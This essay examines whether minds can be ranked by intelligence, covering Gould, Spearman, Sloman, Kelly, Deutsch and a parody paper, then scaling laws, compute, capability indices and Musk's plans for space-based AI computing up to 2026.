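*The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, is a history of attempts to rank people by intelligence. It retells how the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton ranked human races in the nineteenth century by the size of their skulls, which he measured by filling them with mustard seed and later with lead shot. Gould blamed these attempts on two habits of thought, reification and ranking. Reification treats an abstract word such as "intelligence" as the name of a single thing inside the head. Ranking arranges complicated variety along one ascending line.

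Gould argued that Morton had unconsciously skewed his skull measurements to fit his expectations. This charge now looks weak, because Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about three hundred of the skulls in 2011 and found Morton's figures mostly accurate, although other scholars have defended parts of Gould's analysis. But even accurate skull volumes are not evidence about intelligence until someone shows that the two are correlated, which Morton had not done.

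Gould's more technical argument was against g, or general intelligence. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, and he explained the pattern by a single underlying factor. Statisticians find this factor by drawing an axis through the test scores that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. Gould pointed out that the axes can be drawn differently. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated them and got several separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, instead of one dominant factor. Both descriptions fit the same scores, so Gould concluded that the mathematics could not prove that g exists.

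Rotating the axes does not remove the correlations, however. Children who are good with words still tend to be good with shapes, and Thurstone's separate abilities were themselves correlated. A single score therefore summarises something about people, but it may not do so for machines. A pocket calculator does arithmetic quickly and has no vocabulary, whereas people who are quick at arithmetic usually have a good vocabulary too.

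### Spaces instead of ladders

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested replacing the single scale with a space of possible minds. *The Universe of Minds*, a survey of such proposals by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), begins with Sloman's 1984 paper on the structure of that space. Sloman thought the space had many gaps and jumps, with neither a clean border between things with minds and things without nor a smooth transition from one to the other. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by their designs.

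Sloman's distinctions include whether a mind takes one step at a time or many at once, whether it can model other minds, whether it can put off a goal, and whether it moves about or stays put. Yampolskiy lists fourteen such pairs, which would give 16,384 kinds of mind if they combined freely. A mind that can put off a goal can do more than one that has to pursue it at once, but for other pairs, such as moving or staying put, neither side is better. In a later text Sloman related possible designs to possible "niches", or sets of requirements, and argued that comparing designs usually produces an analysis of trade-offs instead of a yes or no. A bat's mind suits hunting moths in the dark and a falcon's suits diving on pigeons in daylight, and neither animal would manage in the other's niche.

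In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman urged researchers to study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, rather than only adult human ones. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan later took up Sloman's phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), where he included extraterrestrial minds and forms of mind that evolution could have produced but never did.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, brought the idea to a wide audience. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, described human intelligence as a society of intelligences that occupies a small corner of the possible types. Kelly (2017) used this idea to attack the rankings in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He objected that Bostrom and others depict intelligence as a line, like a scale of loudness, with small animals at the low end and geniuses near the top. He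 challenged anyone to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a parrot, from least to most intelligent. No existing measurement can produce such a ranking. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. He is right that bacteria are as highly evolved as people, since every living species descends from three billion years of unbroken successful reproduction. But equal ancestry does not rule out a ranking by intelligence, just as it does not rule out ranking a cheetah above a tortoise for speed.

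His better evidence is that animals beat people at particular mental tasks. He exaggerates, though, when he says that a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. In a 1991 experiment, Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman found that grey squirrels could return to nuts they had buried up to twelve days before. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, would have been a better example, because it finds thousands of its own buried stores of pine seeds many months later.

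Yampolskiy's survey also contains a list of possible minds that Kelly drew up in 2007. It includes a very fast human mind, a hive mind made of smaller minds, a general intelligence without self-awareness, and a mind so slow and spread out that nobody would notice it. It also includes a "mind capable of creating greater mind", followed by a mind that can create one of those, and so on. "Greater" only makes sense if some minds rank above others, so Kelly's list contains a small ladder of the kind he later rejected. The futurist J. Storrs Hall had the opposite problem with his stages for a developing AI. They run from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman", but one of them, "allohuman", means as capable as humans in different areas, so it lies beside the human level instead of above or below it.

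Yampolskiy shows that it is easy to rank all minds if the ranking doesn't have to mean anything. He treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore also a whole number. Minds can then be put in numerical order, with a smallest but no largest. To prove that the list never ends, he takes a mind with a favourite number and repeatedly copies it, raising the favourite number by one each time. A mind's place in this order doesn't indicate what the mind can do, and a useful ranking has to order minds by something people want to know.

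### Comparing minds with several abilities

Some minds may be smarter than others even if intelligence has many dimensions. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post answering Kelly, gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs separate skills to run, throw, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is better at each of these than the post's author, and is therefore a vastly better player.

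Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order. One mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If each is better at something, the rule leaves the pair unranked. Suppose that three minds have scores out of ten for remembering places and for reasoning:

| Mind | Places | Reasoning | Simple total | Total if places count double | Total if reasoning counts double |
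|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 13 |

B is better than A at both reasoning and memory for places, so B ranks above A. C has by far the best memory for places and by far the worst reasoning, so it ranks neither above nor below the other two. Adding up the scores puts all three in a single order, but C's position depends on the weights. C ties for last if the two scores count equally, comes first if memory for places counts double, and comes last if reasoning does. B stays above A whatever positive weights are used, and however the tests are marked, as long as a better performance still earns a higher mark.

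Kelly's conclusion is therefore too strong, since "B is smarter than A" has a clear meaning here. He is right that the phrase has no clear meaning for C, and pairs like that become more common as the number of abilities grows. If a lead in one ability gave no reason to expect a lead in another, one of two minds would lead in both of two abilities half the time, but in all of ten abilities only once in 512 comparisons. In people, as Spearman found, abilities tend to go together, which makes clear cases more common. Whether a bigger machine leads a smaller one in most abilities depends on whether its extra computing improves them all, and only tests on actual machines can answer that.

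A reader of the Princeton post raised a harder problem, which is that people agree on the skills that make a good centre fielder but not on those that make up intelligence. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of skills. They defined a machine's intelligence as its average success across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so one that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight.

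The length of a program depends on the programming language, however. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that, with a suitable choice of language, any agent that a computer can run is rated nearly as intelligent as possible. They also proved that no agent outranks any other in the partial order when every environment that a computer can run counts. This is because whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the weaker one does. For example, a calculator would fail a test that rewards answering 54 to seven times eight.

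Someone therefore has to choose which tasks matter before one mind can be ranked above another. Bostrom makes this choice in his definition of superintelligence with the phrase "domains of interest". The choice depends on people and their purposes, but it need not be arbitrary, since nearly everyone would include medicine and leave out multiplying incorrectly. Measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposes, is also a choice about what matters.

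Kelly also argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The trade-off is real for minds of the same size, but the rankings compare minds of very unequal size. A large enough machine could contain a specialist for each task, just as a workshop can hold a better saw, file and corkscrew than a penknife can. Single language models already translate, converse and write programs, a breadth that looked less likely when Kelly wrote.

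### How far intelligence extends

Kelly also doubts that intelligence can keep growing. He argues that science has found no infinite physical quantity, since temperature, speed, space and time all have limits, and he asks why the limit of intelligence should lie far above human beings instead of at their level or just beyond it. But light, which sets the limit in his own example of speed, travels about thirty million times as fast as a human sprinter, so the existence of a limit does not show that it lies near the human level. In chess, Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov showed that the limit was above the human level.

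When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, each of which requires an exponential improvement in computing and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly took this as a concession, because effort would then be growing exponentially while results rose one step at a time. Kurzweil's reply also changes what the largest numbers in the rankings mean. If each level took ten times as much computing as the one below, de Garis's asteroid-sized artilect, with 10^36 times the computing of a human brain, would be 36 levels above a person. That gap may still be enormous, but nobody knows how much intelligence each level adds.

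Another objection is to what Kelly calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. Working out how cells age requires experiments as well as thinking about existing papers, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Simulations run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone still has to test them against the real thing. If a research project spends half its time waiting for cells to grow, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it by at most half.

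The argument holds for a machine that is merely fast, but a better thinker could also choose better experiments, run more of them at once, or get more from old results. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. But astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity and no new instrument. Simulations can also work well when they leave things out. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead in seconds because nearly every detail of the Moon is irrelevant to its path. How much a superhuman researcher could discover without new data probably varies greatly between sciences.

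### Deutsch and universal explainers

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, also rejects the hierarchy of intelligence, but his reason contradicts Kelly's view that human intelligence is a narrow specialism. Deutsch argues that humans are already capable of understanding everything there is to understand, so no mind can be higher in kind.

David Deutsch starts from universal computation. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it. Ordinary computers can do this too, apart from their limited memory, and so can a patient person with enough paper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that people are also universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. The forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reprints the passage in which he answers the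 astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

Deutsch replies that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, people can extend it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is something else that no such aid could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is as arbitrary as believing in the Greek gods.

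On this view, the three giant computers that Sandberg sketched would be people with a great deal of memory if someone gave them suitable programs. In an interview with Nautilus, Deutsch extended the word "people" beyond humans on Earth to other beings who can create explanations. He also denies that brain size explains human progress. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) claims that for most of the history of the species "our ancestors were barely people", and that inadequate brains were not the cause. History supports him on this point. People with brains like those of today lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone wrote down a law of physics, so brains alone cannot account for science.

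On his podcast, in the episode *David Deutsch*, Patel asked Deutsch why, if hardware matters so little, some adults fail to add up a bank deposit slip and the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences lie in what people have learned and want to learn. He suggested that the twins' scores might be similar because parents unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. Patel also mentioned that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and so accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ.

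Deutsch's answer about the twins is weak, because it depends on a trait that nobody has identified and that would have to affect adoptive parents in different families in the same way. His main argument does not depend on it. Two universal computers can run the same programs at very different speeds, so people could differ in their hardware and still be able to understand the same things. He even guesses that precise changes to the neurons could give an ape's brain a human intellect, although it has far less memory than a person's.

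The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the choice he offers Rees. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, so one species can understand an explanation that another cannot. Deutsch can rule out the same gap between people and some higher mind only if there is a single threshold of understanding and humans have already passed it. In the passages that the forum thread reprints, he allows that other levels of universality are conceivable and adopts the single jump "tentatively". That conjecture is reasonable, but he does not prove it.

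Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, speed and memory can limit what they do in practice. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out by hand how the weather over part of Europe should have changed in six hours one day in 1910. The preparation and arithmetic took him about six weeks, some 170 times as long as the period they covered, and the result was badly wrong. He later estimated that it would take 64,000 people to calculate the whole globe's weather as fast as it happened. Forecasting computers do the same kind of arithmetic, and a person could repeat every step by hand, but not in time to decide whether to close an airport tomorrow.

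Deutsch accepts part of this. He told Patel that many travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. There is a sharper example in his own field, quantum computing. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no physical machine, however intelligent, can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. A more intelligent machine might only solve problems using less time or memory, as a quantum computer would when splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the encryption on the internet is secure because ordinary computers would take far too long to do this. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could do it in days, allowing its user to read the encrypted messages.

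Deutsch's remedy is to add hardware to people. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. One participant in the forum thread objected that a person who has only followed the steps has not understood the result. Someone with fast enough hardware, joined closely enough to the brain, might come to understand it, but could not go back and explain it to their former self. The remedy also restores a ranking by scale, because a person with a planet of extra hardware would have far more speed and memory than a person without it. Deutsch's argument counts against Vinge's strong superhumanity and Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but not against superiority in speed or number.

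Kelly argues against universality on the ground that the theory assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. He infers that only similar physical materials can produce equivalent thinking in real time, so a very human-like mind would need something like living brain tissue. The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A silicon copy would lag behind if silicon were slower than neurons at the relevant task, but if silicon were faster, the copy could wait to match their speed.

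Yampolskiy offers a proof that some minds are beyond human understanding. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that other minds have more, so no human could fully understand them. This sets a very high standard for understanding. Moravec put the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, and half a dozen of today's large hard drives hold more than that. The drives therefore have more possible states than a brain, yet engineers understand how they work, even though nobody can keep all their contents in mind. Deutsch could accept the proof if understanding means keeping every detail in mind, because an explanation leaves out nearly all the detail.

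### A parody about size

On 1 April 2017, Ben Garfinkel, Max Tegmark, Anders Sandberg and six others mocked sceptics of superintelligence in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017), which offers seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. Several are familiar objections to superintelligence with "large" in place of "intelligent". One parodies the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes produce any experience, by contrasting physical size with a deeper sense of "living large". Another imitates Penrose by combining Gödel's theorem with quantum mechanics.

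The second argument in "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" parodies the complaint that intelligence has no single measure. A machine could match a human in height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of its girth multiplied by the square of its height. The paper argues that since nobody has said which measure counts, "human-level largeness" means nothing, and every future machine will be larger than a human on some measures and smaller on others. It concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a person on all the usual measures. A partial order allows for this, since one thing can exceed another on every measure however many there are.

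The comparison with size fails because size has a few well-understood measures linked by geometry. If an engineer doubles every length of a machine, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so it becomes larger on all three measures. No known law links memory for places to reasoning in this way, and intelligence cannot be measured directly, as volume can. Readers also know in advance that the parody's conclusion is false, because they have seen ships. The parody therefore shows that the sceptics' form of argument is unreliable, but it gives no evidence that a mind can exceed people in every ability, as a ship exceeds them in every measure of size.

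The third argument, on the "universality of human largeness", is probably aimed at Deutsch. People can stand on chairs, put on thick sweaters, or climb on one another's shoulders, and human towers have reached twelve metres. The argument is that no machine could really be larger than a human, because no physical law limits how large people can become by such means. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from unlimited human potential that human superiority is safe, since standing on a chair does not make a person a giant, and people who could one day add hardware have not added it yet.

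It is less fair to Deutsch, who never denies that machines can be faster or store more. He claims that they could not understand any kind of thing that people cannot. Knowledge also differs from a chair, because someone who steps off a chair loses the extra height, while a person who works through a proof on paper can understand it, remember it, and use it in the next proof.

### Where the ladder comes from

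Some critics ask why people find ranking minds so natural. Gould's history of skull measurement and IQ testing was partly an answer, and a comment in The New Atlantis on Kelly's essay similarly accuses AI futurists of "false reification".

In "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave, of the University of Cambridge, argued that for centuries powerful men had used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over women, colonised peoples and those they classed as lower races. In his view this history still affects discussions of AI. People who are used to treating intelligence as a right to rule will expect a more intelligent machine to take over, and those who have benefited from that belief may fear this most.

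In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found a different ancestry by comparing the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is corrupt or limited, a transformation is coming soon, and the fortunate will live in a perfected world in new bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, uploading takes the place of resurrection. Geraci also argued that such promises bring robotics researchers prestige and funding. His comparison fits much of the older material too. Bernal imagined humanity dissolving into light, and Asimov's last computer begins creation again. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, the whole universe wakes up. Kelly thinks the assumptions behind superhuman AI lack evidence, and he calls belief in it "a myth" and close to religion.

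The parody also traces the belief in large machines to evolution. Early humans had good reason to fear anyone larger than themselves, and we have inherited that fear. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that "we can safely assume this belief to be false". But a belief's origin does not make it false, and people who fear large things are right that some machines are large.

The origins of a belief can still matter. Someone who looks at a clock, believes that it is three, and then learns that the clock stopped last week needs another source for the time, though it may still be three. The effect of a discovery about origins likewise depends on what other evidence supports the belief. Kurzweil may have longed for immortality, but anyone can check his forecast of the price of computing against price lists, and it has proved too optimistic. There is also public evidence for and against the capability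 claim, from chess programs to weather forecasts, and neither Cave's history nor Geraci's can replace it.

De Garis's Cosmists rely on a feeling that greater intelligence deserves greater moral weight when they value one artilect above trillions of trillions of trillions of humans. If Cave is right that people acquired this feeling largely because it suited those in power, then it is not good evidence, even if it happens to be correct, and the Cosmists need some other reason. Cave's history does less to undermine the fear of superintelligence, because someone can worry that a very capable machine with the wrong goals could harm people without believing that it would have a right to rule them.

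Critics of the rankings have motives too. In 1950 Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected it was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. A futurist who dismisses Kelly or Deutsch for having such a motive makes the same mistake as a critic who dismisses Kurzweil for sounding like a prophet.

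## Scale as a strategy for large AI models, 2020–2026

When Kelly and Kurzweil argued about whether more computing would keep making machines more intelligent, neither had a machine that could settle the question. By 2020 researchers could experiment on large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers can train the same design at many sizes and measure how well each one predicts, so researchers could plot the capability claim, that more computing lets a mind do more, on a graph. AI companies planned their spending around that graph, and by 2026 the head of one of them was talking about machines on the scale of Bradbury's.

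Size in this work usually means training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Moravec and Kurzweil instead used operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total.

### How error falls with computing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

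Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When they divided the computing well between the size of the model and the length of its training, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, about what the $1,999 graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025 can do in ten days. With one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, meaning the model typically assigned the right token a probability of 7%. With ten petaflop-days, the loss is 2.37 and the probability 9%. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes a million times as much compute.

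The curve describes particular experiments, and others give different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, calls such laws local empirical models. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must stop falling somewhere, since nobody can fully predict what people will write. They expected their formulas to fail by about 10^4 petaflop-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best performance there. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than twenty times that much computation to train GPT-4 in 2023, and later models have performed better than GPT-4.

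The conjecture depended on advice from Kaplan and colleagues that turned out to be wrong. They recommended using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the difference to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every run, which understated how well short runs could perform.

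Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, despite being a quarter of the size. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, had used nearly 50% more training compute than Chinchilla. In 2022, ranking Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing NLG by parameters or training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

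Their own formula for the loss has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. If either N or D is too small, increasing the other soon stops helping. E remains however large both become, because some text is unpredictable, such as the digits of a stranger's telephone number.

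### Prediction error and ability

The scaling laws describe prediction error, and no known formula converts it into intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower error would bring better performance on useful tasks, and noted that a smooth improvement in average error could hide large changes in what a model can do.

Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00046. By Kaplan's formula, a model at ten petaflop-days would get the same reduction from 0.4% more compute, so learning arithmetic would hardly show on a graph of loss against compute.

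Gradual improvement can also look sudden. If a model gets each step of a problem right 80% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will solve about one in ninety twenty-step problems. At 99% per step, it will solve about four in five. Someone who counted only solved problems might think the model had crossed one of the barriers in Lem's *Golem XIV*, even though its accuracy on single steps had risen steadily.

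Researchers therefore need tests of ability as well as the loss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines results from nearly forty sets of test questions into one score. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130. Epoch chose the tests, so the objection that someone has to decide which tasks matter applies here too. Still, researchers can use the scores to compare models on the same tasks.

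### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to ...". These resources, he wrote, are chiefly training compute, data and the computing used when the model runs. If he is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Kurzweil had made much the same claim to Kelly.

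The sentence cannot be literally true, since the logarithm of a sum in dollars differs from the logarithm of the same sum in cents. It makes sense as a claim about differences, and there it can be tested on models that differ in size and little else. Meta released a family of such models, Llama 3, within eight months of 2024. Epoch's table gives scores and estimates of training compute for several of them, including these three:

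- Llama 3.1 8B: 1.2 × 10^24 operations, score 115.1
- Llama 3.1 70B: 7.9 × 10^24 operations, score 125.4
- Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25 operations, score 129.0

The largest model used 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.9 points higher, a gain of about nine points for every tenfold increase in compute. The gain per tenfold increase was nearly thirteen points at the lower end and about five at the upper end. The smallest model's score is uncertain by several points, so the three scores are not enough to tell whether the returns are constant, as Altman's rule requires, or shrinking.

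tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used the Llama family in this way to predict how well OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should do. GPT-4.5 came out the same month as Altman's post, and OpenAI called it its ["largest and most knowledgeable model yet"] in the model's system card. tmychow found that it did as well as the Llama trend predicted, or better. Epoch's figures agree. GPT-4.5 took about 18 times the training compute of GPT-4 and scored 11.8 points more, again about nine points per tenfold increase. The true effect of compute must be somewhat smaller, since OpenAI had also had two years to improve its methods.

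Altman's second observation limits how long any such line can hold. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and gave the example of GPT-4o, whose price per token in mid-2024 was about 150 times lower than GPT-4's in early 2023 (quoted in Willison 2025). GPT-4o was not a weaker model, as it scored about three points higher than GPT-4. Prices reflect competition as well as computing, but if the same ability costs a tenth as much each year, a fixed sum of money buys one more step on Altman's logarithmic scale every year, and a ranking by resources would need to include its date.

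### Models that scored higher with less training

OpenAI's next large release broke the pattern. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Epoch's table shows how far compute and scores can diverge, with the models here in order of compute:

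| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
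| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 |

GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute. At the Llama rate, it should have scored seven points less than GPT-4.5. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more about its training, and Epoch is confident of its figure for DeepSeek-R1, which matched GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of GPT-5's compute and less than half of GPT-4's.

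Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI changed the kind of training it paid for. Pre-training, the stage that the scaling laws describe, teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the model for use, and until recently it took about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, companies found an effective way to scale up post-training. They gave the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write out long attempts, and reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Epoch estimates that the method cuts the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, though the figure rests on limited data and varies with the test. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same performance with the same post-training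 budget and only $20 million of pre-training.

DeepSeek's two models from that winter show the effect most directly, because the company made R1 by giving V3 this extra training. The training raised compute by about 6% and the score by 6.7 points. At the Llama rate, the same gain would have taken five times the compute.

OpenAI could have applied the method to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time and computing power for the necessary experiments, with competitors close behind. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, concluded that pre-training was not the best use of compute that year, but he did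 not think it was finished. He expected the returns on the two kinds of training to even out once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Epoch likewise predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Defenders of ranking by compute can fairly object that these figures leave out most of the computing, because they cover only the final training run and not the many experiments before it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the whole effort behind GPT-5 was probably larger than the effort behind GPT-4.5. A big model can also write training text for a small one, and nobody has settled whether the small model's total should then include the big one's. This suggests that companies turn computing into better methods as well as bigger models. But it doesn't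 justify ranking individual models by compute, because a company can use a method in any later model without repeating the research, and a rival can copy it.

### Computing while the model runs

The other omission is the computing that a model uses to answer. A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer, using about 26 times as much computing as one that writes only the answer. DeepSeek-R1's gain over V3 therefore came from a little more training and much more computing per question.

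According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best models without reasoning training. Progress across the whole field also sped up in 2024, at roughly the time this training method arrived. Altman's rule allows for these gains because it counts the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it. GPT-5 is thus a counterexample to any ranking by training compute alone, but not to Altman's rule.

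These models also bear on Vinge's example of the fast dog, because extra time to think became much more useful to language models after a fairly small amount of retraining. That fits his remark about rewiring the dog first. It also suggests that speed and structure, which he treated as two kinds of superhumanity, depend on each other, since a machine must be able to use the extra time. Altman's list of resources includes training compute, running compute and data but omits method, which accounts for much of the difference between the models in Epoch's table.

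GPT-5 has since lost its place at the top. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page the group updates, ranks it 71st of 242 models, 23 points behind the leader. That is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### The sentient sun

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, his AI company and the maker of Grok. In a signed announcement on SpaceX's website, Musk gave the merged company the mission of "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (quoted in Forrester, 2026, *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*). He added that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to generate computing for AI. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article on the deal, says "sentient sun" is presumably a fanciful name for very advanced AI. The phrase also resembles the idea of a Matrioshka brain, but without the physical details. Like Freitas with his sentience quotient,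 Musk uses a word for feeling, though his plans concern only an amount of computing.

*FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reported in November that the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator of radio and satellites, had approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to a million computing satellites. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an investors' article that credits the trade press for the terms, says that each satellite will carry computers drawing 175 kilowatts on average. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. In an August 2026 post, reprinted in Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*, Musk gave the end of 2027 for the first launch.

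The full Starmind constellation would draw 175 gigawatts, about as much power as eight billion human brains, which draw about 160 gigawatts at twenty watts each. A comparison by operations per second depends on the estimate used for the brain. Live Trading News calculates that Starmind could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 low-precision operations per second, which is four times as many as eight billion brains on Moravec's estimate and about a twentieth as many on Kurzweil's later one. There is reason to doubt that either comparison measures intelligence, since the world's data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, a third of the power of all human brains, and nobody supposes that they did a third of humanity's thinking.

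On 16 June 2026 Musk wrote on X that using a millionth of the Sun's power would give over a million times humanity's intelligence. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^20 watts, more than two billion times the power of all human brains. If intelligence were proportional to power, Musk's figure would be conservative, because it would hold even if computers were two thousand times less efficient than brains. The figure is also reasonable when measured in operations per second. With the efficiency of Nvidia's $1,999 card, a machine using that much power would perform nearly 90 million times as many operations per second as all human brains on Moravec's estimate, and nearly 900,000 times as many on Kurzweil's.

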